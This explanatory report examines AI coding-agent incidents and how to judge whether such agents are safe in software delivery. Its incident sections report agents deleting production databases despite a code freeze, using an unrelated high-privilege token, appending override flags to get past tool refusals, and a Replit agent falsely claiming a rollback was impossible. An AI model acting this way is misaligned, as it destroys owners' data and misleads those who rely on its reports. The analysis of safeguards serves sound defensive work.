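Jason Lemkin, who runs the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports Lemkin's claim that the agent deleted a database despite instructions not to change any code without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data*.

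The agent's best-documented false claim came after the deletion, when it told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In a later post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin said the rollback did work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Such a false report can do more harm than the deletion, because an owner who trusts it may give up on recoverable data.

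The agent could delete the records because Replit had not separated the development database from the production one. The code freeze was only text in the agent's input and did not remove any of its permissions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company began separating the two databases automatically over the following weekend. The Stack quotes Masad as saying that backups allowed a one-click restore.

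### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending, went down for about 13 hours in one mainland China region, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, attributed the outage to Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* summarises the newspaper's claim that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

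Kiro's mistake may not have involved a factual error. Engineers often delete and rebuild a broken environment, and the only mistake may have been doing so to one that customers were using. According to the sources in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the AI tools had the same permissions as staff but did not go through the usual approval. Adversa AI adds that production changes normally needed approval from two people, but the engineer's unusually broad permissions bypassed this requirement. It also reports that engineers rebuilt the environment from backups and infrastructure templates.

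Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. A spokesperson said Kiro asks for authorization before acting unless users change that setting, PYMNTS reports in *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because both attribute the outage to excessive access and Amazon's statement doesn't describe what Kiro did with that access. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have caused the same outage. But its remedies included mandatory peer review for production access, which suggests that a second person might have prevented it.

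The accounts conflict on whether there was another outage. The Decoder quotes a senior AWS employee as saying there had been at least two outages after engineers let an agent resolve a problem on its own. Amazon calls the report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". The employee is anonymous and Amazon has a reputation to protect, so neither account settles the matter.

### PocketOS, April 2026

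In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane gives the founder's account of an April 24 incident at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the production database, and the deletion erased it in nine seconds.

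When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. The explanation is plausible, but the model generated it afterward, so it is weak evidence of what produced the command.

A later report, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), describes the credential as an AWS key, but PocketOS and Railway both say it was a Railway token. Crane writes that PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and that the agent found it in a file unrelated to its task. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token was on the user's machine.

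Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about why the token could do so much. Crane says that every Railway token has full power and that nothing warned him. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers narrower tokens, such as ones limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that its token-creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Those limits mainly control where a token works, and Crane also wanted limits on which operations it allows. Even a token restricted to the production project could probably still have deleted that project's database.

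More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and he was helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data from its own backups. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) reports that both sides confirmed the recovery, and Crane said it took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive knew of the problem. Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters, but the deletion had made the customer's backups appear unavailable.

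Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older API the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that API. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

### A live database in place of a disposable one, July 2026

A developer gave Claude Opus 5 access to a personal website's live database and asked it to fix the database's structure and content. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), on July 28 the agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. For this comparison, the database tool Prisma can rebuild the structure in a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties first. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the address of the shadow database.

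*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains how easily this can happen. Prisma normally creates the shadow database itself, but many hosting services don't allow that, so the user has to supply an address. Prisma then wipes whatever is at that address without a confirmation prompt. Madden, who leads the engineering team behind Prisma, blames such cases more on tools than on agents, and uses this one to promote a new version that needs no shadow database.

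Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the command emptied or removed all 22 tables. Two disappeared completely because Prisma used outdated files for the rebuild that didn't include them. The agent noticed the damage and reported it without being asked.

Antipov writes that backups saved only part of the data. According to the AI Incident Database entry, the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content, while Adversa AI cites a final update in which the developer said everything was back within hours. All three accounts rely on Reddit posts by one person, the developer, who had granted the access and described the site as a low-stakes project.

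People make this mistake too. In the support request *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi reports personally running the same command with a production address. The database served a live business, the user's free plan included no backups, and Railway's automated reply offered no recovery. The human error did more lasting damage than the agent's because nobody had a copy of the data.

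### Would a more accurate model have helped?

Adversa AI argues that almost none of its nine incidents were hallucinations. In one, Google's Antigravity agent tried to clear a cache inside a project folder. The folder's path contained spaces and the command lacked working quotation marks, so Windows read the path only as far as `D:\` and deleted the contents of the whole drive. The agent's aim was reasonable, and the error was in how the system interpreted the command.

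Adversa AI is right under the narrow definition, since these agents didn't invent a package or function, but under the broader one, an agent that treats a live database as disposable is acting on something untrue. In either case, a person or program has to check what the command will affect. Looking up names won't catch the mistake, because the database and the drive both exist.

Adversa AI, which sells the controls it recommends, also argues that a model with a tenth of the errors would still wipe drives, and that this is "arguably worse" because people become less careful when failures are rare. The first claim is true, but the second is true only if people become far less careful. If a team stops nine out of ten destructive commands today, abandoning every check would only cancel the tenfold improvement. The team would be worse off only if it also gave the agent access to more valuable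 systems, which could happen but isn't inevitable.

### Why the counts give no error rate

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the data security company Cyera, gives the largest published count of cases in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. It lists 188 cases, drawn from 7,246 reports in incident databases, research, the security press and online forums between September 2023 and May 2026. Halamish and Tokarev used Claude Opus 4.7 to sort the reports and then reviewed the results by hand.

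The analysis counts 59 cases of poor access control, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage, for a total of 218. Some cases may belong to two categories, but Halamish and Tokarev don't say so. The damage category includes 65 deletions similar to the incidents above, but also robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers. Halamish and Tokarev write that some of PocketOS's data was permanently lost, although both companies had said a month earlier that Railway had restored it. They also present both disputed AWS outages as established fact.

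Many incidents are also missing. Halamish and Tokarev expect that companies keep quiet about data exposure and excessive permissions, or never notice them. An engineer at a bank probably can't post about a deleted home directory on Reddit, as an independent developer can. Some lists omit even well-known cases, such as PocketOS, which isn't among Adversa AI's nine. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the subject, since its *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) promotes a product for controlling agents.

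Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't provide a failure rate, because nobody has counted the times an agent worked on a production system without causing harm. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. Agents may have become more dangerous, but many more people were also using them, and journalists had begun to look for such stories.

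*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey by Undo, which sells debugging tools and so has a commercial interest in the findings. Undo questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies in July and August. 81% said their organisation had suffered a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months, and 93% said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem's cause.

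These percentages count organisations that had at least one bad outcome. If each of $n$ AI-assisted changes independently causes an incident with probability $p$, the chance of at least one incident is $1 - (1-p)^n$. A result of 81% is therefore consistent with about 3.3% of changes causing an incident if each organisation made 50 changes in six months, or about 0.017% (one in 6,000) if each made 10,000. Similarly, the 93% would mean that 12% of diagnoses were wrong if each company had made 20 of them, but only 0.5% if each had made 500. The answers also depend on the leaders' opinions of what caused each incident, and large companies with complex, critical software may not be typical.

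Measuring an error rate requires a fixed set of tasks and a record of every attempt, including the successes. For diagnosis, a test could introduce known faults into a working system and count how often the model finds the cause. Infrastructure files and deployment settings need several tests, because a file can be valid and create everything requested while leaving a database open to the internet. These tests also have to start with existing resources, because renaming a database can delete the original, and a test on an empty cloud account would miss that.

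### Which safeguards would have stopped these incidents

The table judges the ordinary safeguards against the Terraform example and the four incidents, assuming that the published accounts are accurate.

| Safeguard | Terraform rename | Replit | Kiro | PocketOS | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, limited credentials | No, the job must manage the database | Yes | Probably | Yes, if the agent can't read other keys | Yes |
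| Read-only access by default | Only until the change needs write access | Yes | Yes | No, the agent found another key | Yes |
| Previewed plan | Yes, if someone notices the deletion | Perhaps | Probably | No, the deletion request had no preview | No |
| Enforced approval for deletion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the tool treats the command as destructive |
| Backups outside the agent's reach | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Shortens the outage | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |
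| Staged release | Yes | No | Perhaps | No | No |

Separate credentials protect a live database even when the agent's assumption is wrong. An agent that has only the test database's password can't empty the live database, whatever address it uses. At PocketOS, giving the agent only a staging password would not have been enough, because it could read a key with more access from another file. The company would also have had to run the agent somewhere it couldn't read that file.

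Read-only access is a good default, but it doesn't work for tasks that require changes. The developer in the July case wanted the agent to repair the database, and might have lifted a read-only restriction the first time it blocked the agent. It is safer to let the agent change a copy of the database and have a person or a pipeline apply the tested changes to the live one.

Running a preview can itself be destructive, as happened in the July case. The purpose of `prisma migrate diff` is to show a difference, but producing that output caused the destruction as a side effect. A reviewer who knew only the command's name could reasonably have let it run.

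Requiring approval for a risky operation works only if the agent can't give the approval itself. Madden describes tools that refuse a risky operation and then print the option that overrides the refusal, which an agent can add to its next command. In one case, an agent did this and dropped 87 tables. When recent versions of Prisma detect an agent, they refuse the most destructive commands until a person consents. Crane proposes that the hosting provider ask for confirmation by a separate route, such as a text message.

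The person approving also has to understand the request. In October 2025, Claude Code deleted every file its user owned on a Linux system, even though its permission checks were on. Adversa AI reports that the user had approved the command, and that the checks hadn't detected how much it would delete once the system expanded it. A request to delete volume `3d2c42fb` also doesn't show what would be lost. Naming the production database and the date of its last backup would give the reader a reason to stop. Agents also produce so many requests that people approve them by habit or turn them off, so it makes sense to require approval only for the few actions that nobody can undo.

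Backups largely determined how much the owners recovered after these incidents. In Adversa AI's list, owners recovered fully in three cases, all involving hosted databases or cloud services, and partly in two. They recovered nothing in four cases, all involving files on someone's own computer. In September 2026, an agent rebuilding a test environment mistook links for real folders and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The agent also damaged the Git repository that held the files' history, and commenters criticised the lack of a remote copy.

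A backup therefore needs its own credentials, stored where the agent can't read them, and someone has to practise restoring it. PocketOS didn't know for about two days that a usable copy existed. A deletion delay such as Railway's 48 hours is a cheaper form of the same protection, but it doesn't help with commands run inside a database to delete its contents.

Staged release means applying a change to a test system first, then to a small part of production, and continuing only if nothing breaks. It would probably catch the Terraform rename, because the test database would suddenly be empty. It does little to stop an agent that sends commands straight to production, since those commands bypass the release process. It also requires the stages to be isolated from each other. The PocketOS agent was working in staging when it deleted the production database.

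## What it means to call an AI system safe in software delivery

None of these safeguards prevents every kind of damage. Calling an agent "safe" therefore means little unless someone says which harms they have ruled out, for which task, and how much risk remains. The main definitions of safety can lead to different decisions about the same agent.

### Tolerable risk, uncertainty and the whole system

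ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable." Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A risk is tolerable if people accept it in a given context, under the current values of society. By this definition, an agent that makes mistakes can still be safe if the risk from those mistakes is tolerable.

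The definition does not specify who decides what is tolerable. A team saves time by having an agent write its password-reset page, but the team's customers bear most of the harm if someone takes over their accounts. ISO/IEC list cost-effectiveness among the factors that determine what is tolerable, and call for a review of the tolerable level when new technology makes improvements affordable. A 1% rate of flawed changes might be tolerable while finding the flaws takes hours of expert work, but not once a cheap automatic check can remove most of them.

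The guide defines harm as injury, or damage to health, property or the environment. This definition fits software delivery poorly, because in a typical loss an attacker copies a customer table and leaves the original intact. In *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson defines safety more broadly as the absence of losses, including damage to a business and losses that someone causes on purpose.

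Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, defines safety as reducing both the risk of harmful events and the epistemic uncertainty about them. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known, and epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of those probabilities. Suppose two teams each test a coding agent on 1,000 tasks and find one serious mistake. The first team took its tasks from its own repository, while the second used a public benchmark unlike anything it builds. The second team knows much less about how its agent will behave in its own code, so its agent is less safe by Varshney's definition.

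By this definition, testing an agent can make it safer even if the team changes nothing afterwards, which is odd. The definition makes more sense as a description of what a team can reasonably rely on. It also applies only where mistakes do real harm. A web portal that chooses headlines can learn from billions of clicks, and a bad choice does little harm, so Varshney considers it enough to minimise the average error. Medical diagnosis is different because errors hurt people and the training data may not resemble the patients. One pull request can contain both kinds of work, such as a new page title and a new login check.

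Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that "Safety is a system property, not a component property" (quoted in Understanding Society's *System safety engineering*, 2014). Leveson's column in Communications of the ACM gives the example of a gun fired in an empty desert and then in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but only the first shot is safe. Similarly, navigation software from the Ariane 4 rocket caused no trouble in that launcher but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in Ariane 5.

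The column also describes how such accidents happen. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, acts on a model of what it controls. Most accidents occur when that model is wrong and the controller does something that would have been right in a different situation. This fits the agent incidents well. The agent at PocketOS, for example, deleted a storage volume that it mistook for part of the staging environment.

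Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the same idea to language models in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil. A phishing email can be identical to an ordinary business email, because the harmful part is the web page it links to, which the model never receives. A model that refused to write any such email would also refuse honest requests. The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to accidents.

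### Safe, reliable and secure

Reliability means doing a job consistently, and security means resisting people who want to cause harm. A system can be reliable, secure or safe without being the other two.

A password-reset page that always emails a working link is reliable. But if it builds that link from the account number and the date, it is neither secure nor safe, because anyone who notices the pattern can take over any account. An internal agent that no outsider can reach or influence may be secure, but if it often misreads its instructions and sometimes deletes live accounts, it is neither reliable nor safe. A prototype reset page that fails half the time and is easy to hijack can still be safe if it runs in an isolated container with made-up accounts and cannot send email.

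AI developers often use "safe" in yet another sense. In *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI*, an episode of The Prodcast, Google's podcast about running production software, Barnes, a product manager for Gemini safety, first listed content that the models should not produce, such as bomb-making instructions, and then help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A host then asked how engineers could keep a model from deleting the main file system of a production cluster. Ferreira, a technical lead on the same team, answered that the right behaviour differs between clients and that the tools for adjusting it were still maturing. A supplier's statement that its model is safe may therefore not cover the risk of the model damaging a customer's database.

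### How much depends on the model

A better model still helps everyone who uses it. If a supplier cuts the share of changes with a missing permission check from 3% to 1%, and nothing else changes, the expected loss from that mistake falls by two-thirds for every customer, including small teams with no security staff. Safeguards outside the model protect only the teams that set them up. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a May 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket rules for either are unhelpful.

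The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider work on models useless. Evidence about a model can show that it is safer than its predecessor, but whether a system is safe depends on a threshold, which should be set according to what the system can damage. In the earlier example, a model that made a tenth as many errors still left a large expected loss on the build machine.

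Suppliers can't settle whether a model is safe by analysing every possible use of it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe a similar problem in the car industry, where a standard lets engineers assess a part separately from any particular vehicle. One of the three advised on an electric motor that might drive a single wheel or a whole axle. They found the range of possible arrangements harder to analyse than one actual design. A coding model has far more possible uses than a motor.

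A shared model can also be a common cause of failure, because one fault in it can break several things at about the same time. For example, a faulty update reaches every customer as quickly as an improvement does.

At the other extreme, some systems restrict the model so tightly that its abilities hardly matter. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the example of a program that can only answer "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". No model, however capable, could escape or attack anything through that program. But a system with few possible outputs can still be unsafe. An AI reviewer that can only answer "merge" or "block" can let a vulnerability into production, because the pipeline acts on its answer.

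### Error budgets

Engineers who run large services already set limits on how much failure they will accept. In site reliability engineering, an approach that Google developed, a team sets a target such as 99.9% availability and treats the remaining 0.1% as an error budget. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so the reset page may be down for 43.2 of them. If a bad release takes it down for 30 minutes, the team has 13.2 minutes left. When the budget runs out, the team stops releasing new features and works on stability. The same rule can cover changes written by people and by agents.

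Error budgets suit outages because monitoring usually detects them quickly, one minute of downtime does roughly as much harm as another, and most of the harm ends when the service returns. Leaked secrets differ in all three respects. A target of keeping 99.9% of secrets safe would allow a company with 1,000 keys to leak one, which might be the key to the customer database. The company might not discover the leak for months, and replacing the key would not recover data already stolen.

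Averages also give little protection against an adversary who needs only one success. Suppose a login system blocks each attack with a probability of 99.99%, and the attempts are independent. An attacker who tries 10,000 times succeeds at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

If exactly one of an attacker's 10,000 attempts succeeded, the attacker would have gained access even though the system failed only 0.01% of the time, a tenth of the failure rate that a 99.9% target allows.

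For this kind of harm, a team can set a budget for near misses instead. McDermid and colleagues suggest something similar for AI developers who promise to keep severe incidents below a set number. Because even one severe incident might be too many, developers could count an incident each time a safeguard has to act, and use several safeguards so that one failure does no damage. A software team might suspend an agent that is blocked three times in a month from reading a production key. The count leaves out any attempt the safeguard missed, so a low number is reassuring only if the team has tested the safeguard.

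### What DORA's surveys report

The best-known evidence on whether AI use makes software delivery less stable comes from DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 survey responses from June and July 2025, associates greater AI use with both higher throughput and greater instability. Throughput covers how often and how quickly changes reach production. DORA measures instability by the share of deployments that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to incidents.

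A year earlier, in 2024, DORA had estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption accompanied a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability, according to a report from the infrastructure vendor Encore (2026). DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget he was not surprised that throughput was the first to improve, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability "kind of comes second".

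These results are self-reported, and people may misjudge how often their team's deployments fail. DORA's estimate, according to its explanation quoted in RedMonk (2025), compares two people with the same traits, environment and processes but different levels of AI use. The comparison is careful, but it can't establish that AI caused the difference. DORA's summary states that AI "increases" instability, whereas Google Cloud (2025) describes a negative relationship between AI adoption and stability, which is closer to what a survey can show. The pattern also isn't universal, since reverts did not become more common at the company He and colleagues studied.

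In the corrected text of its 2025 report, DORA reports that performance rises despite greater instability when teams have a good internal platform (shared tools for building and releasing software). DORA suggests that this is "risk compensation", in which teams accept more failures because the platform makes recovery fast and easy. That can be sensible if the failures are short outages, but not if they expose customer records. Like revert rates, DORA's measures can easily miss hidden vulnerabilities.

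DORA's next major report on the subject, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), is a financial model based on the 2025 research, not a new survey. Its sample calculation assumes that the share of failed changes rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, costing $344,000 in downtime, according to InfoQ (2026). If the company also doubled its monthly deployments from 1,000 to 2,000, its failures would rise from 50 to 120. The report presents the instability as part of a temporary dip while teams learn and adapt their pipelines. That may be right, but the second annual survey still found AI use associated with instability, so the evidence so far doesn't show the dip ending.

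### A safety claim for the password-reset page

In industries such as aerospace, developers often have to present a safety case before anyone may use a system. McDermid and colleagues describe this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. As an illustration, the team with the password-reset page could write a small safety case.

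The agent may edit the reset code and its tests in a container that holds a copy of the repository and made-up accounts. It may open pull requests, but it may not merge them or change any other part of the login system.

| Harm | Bound | Evidence | Check the team relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone guesses a reset link | Less than one chance in $10^{20}$ an hour | Each link contains 128 random bits from an approved function | A scanner rule that blocks any other way of making links |
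| Someone uses an old link | No link works twice or after an hour | Tests with used and expired links | CI blocks the merge if a test fails |
| A link leaks through the logs | No complete link in any log | A test that resets an account and searches the logs for its link | A filter that removes links from logs |
| The agent deletes live accounts | Its credentials cannot do this | The live database refuses a trial deletion | Database and cloud permissions |
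| A hostile package runs | Only approved packages install | A trial installation of an unlisted package fails | The company's registry filter |
| The page goes down | 43.2 minutes a month | Monitoring records | Rollback to the previous version |
| A change has some other security flaw | Under 1% of changes before review, with 95% confidence | 300 trial changes in which experts found no flaw | Security tests and expert review |

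The bound on guessing comes from arithmetic. Suppose 1,000 links are valid and an attacker makes a billion guesses a second for an hour. The chance of hitting any of them is about

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 3.6 \times 10^{12}}{2^{128}} \approx 10^{-23}$$

This holds for any model, provided that the approved function works and the scanner rule catches every attempt to avoid it.

The bounds on links and live accounts deserve more trust than the bound on other flaws, because they depend less on how the agent behaves. ISO/IEC similarly recommend that designers first remove the hazard, then add guards, and only then rely on information for users, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. Withholding the live database's password removes a hazard, while a rule in the agent's prompt against touching that database is closer to an instruction. Replit's code freeze showed that such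 a rule can give little protection.

The claim no longer holds if the team changes the model, its instructions or its tools, gives the agent another credential, or switches off one of the checks. It also lapses if the agent starts working on administrator logins, or if someone discovers an attack that the tests don't cover. The team also reviews the whole claim every 90 days.

If something goes wrong, the team restores the previous version, cancels all outstanding links and ends every login session. It then restores any altered accounts from a backup it has practised using. If an intruder has read private data, the team cannot undo that, and it should state this in the claim.

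Leveson would probably object to the numbers. After examining hundreds of accident reports, Leveson wrote in the column that virtually every accident involved a system whose probabilistic risk assessment had shown that the accident could not or would not happen. Such assessments often assume that parts fail randomly and independently, which is a poor description of software and people, so the team shouldn't multiply the bounds in the table into one overall probability of harm. Each bound is still useful because someone can test it.

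A harder problem is that the table contains only the harms the team thought of. Leveson argues that almost all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not code that fails to meet them. Suppose the requirements allow a reset through any email address on file. A customer gave up an address years ago, and the email provider has since given it to someone else. The address's new owner can take over the customer's account even though every test passes.

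ISO/IEC therefore advise against using "safe" as a label where it adds no information, since people may take it to mean free of risk. Their example is to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". The team could avoid "safe coding agent" and tell colleagues that the agent has no access to live accounts and that experts found no flaw in 300 trial changes.

### What 300 clean trials can support

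If an agent introduces a flaw with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ clean trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent completes 300 trials without introducing a flaw, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its flaw rate is 0.99%. An agent that introduced a flaw in 1% of its changes would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 300 trials without one. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish that. At a 1% rate, about 100 of every 10,000 changes would contain a flaw before the usual review.

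Supporting a bound of one flaw in 10,000 changes would take about 30,000 trials with no flaws. If an expert spends 15 minutes checking each change, 300 trials take 75 hours and 30,000 take 7,500 hours, or roughly four years of one person's work. A single flaw among the original 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

Even the 1% figure depends on experts finding every flaw. If they find only half, the bound doubles to about 2%. The 1% figure also depends on having 300 different tasks. Rahman and colleagues found that a model usually repeats its security flaws when given the same task again. If the team ran 30 tasks ten times each, and each task always gave the same result, it would have only 30 independent trials and a bound of 9.5%.

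The trials must also resemble the agent's real work. A sample of routine changes provides little evidence about rare and difficult ones, and Varshney's definition includes this kind of uncertainty. The model can pass a task to a person when its confidence is low. Varshney calls this the reject option, but points out that a model's confidence means little for inputs unlike its training data. It is safer to require human review of every change that creates links or checks permissions, however confident the model appears.

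### When the model changes

Suppose the team finishes its trials in March and switches to a new model in April. The agent still cannot delete live accounts, because its permissions prevent it. But the 300 trials tested the old model, so they no longer support the 1% bound. The team can't assume the new model is better at this task, even though it may well be better on average. In Veracode's tests, for example, GPT-5.5 scored lower than the older GPT-5 Mini.

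A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. On the Google podcast, Ferreira described targeted fixes that take a couple of hours to train and another couple of hours to deploy. A team can reduce this problem by using a pinned version, if the supplier offers one, and asking whether such fixes affect it. The team's own edits can also change how the model behaves. Barnes pointed out that production systems often combine instructions and data from many sources, which can distract the model or contradict each other. Engineers therefore need to be able to see the full text that the model receives.

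Barnes recommended that engineers write smoke tests, a small set of requests aimed at the failures that would do the most damage, and run them at every update. Smoke tests can detect a large change in behaviour, but they measure failure rates poorly. A new model that failed 2% of such requests would still have a 67% chance of passing a set of 20 independent tests. An 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 2,300 trials of each version. Few teams will run that many for every update, but they can run the smoke tests immediately and have a person review every change the new model makes until fresh trials are complete.

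### Standards and legal duties

NIST publishes voluntary guidance on several parts of the claim that an AI system is safe. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework treats safety, reliability and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI, and the July 2024 generative AI profile suggests actions for risks such as confabulation. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework covers practices for software in general, such as code review, testing and responding to vulnerabilities.

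NIST also published SP 800-218A, a supplement to that framework for generative AI, in July 2024. It mainly concerns organisations that build models or put them into products. A team that only uses a model to write its reset page will find more of what it needs in the general framework. None of this guidance sets a maximum share of flawed changes, so a team that follows all of it still has to choose its own bounds.

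The EU's Cyber Resilience Act binds manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU. It entered into force in December 2024, and its duties begin in stages. Under the adopted text, the reporting duties start on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product, or a severe security incident, must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, it must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

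Most other duties begin on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess their products' cybersecurity risks, choose outside components carefully, release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates for a support period. The Act has no exemption for code written by a model, so the manufacturer remains responsible for it.

A website run purely as an online service generally falls outside the Act. But the same password-reset page can be covered if a product depends on it, as when a phone app cannot work without its maker's account server. The app's maker would need to record which releases contain each of the agent's changes, because the 24 hours begin when the maker learns that someone is exploiting a flaw.
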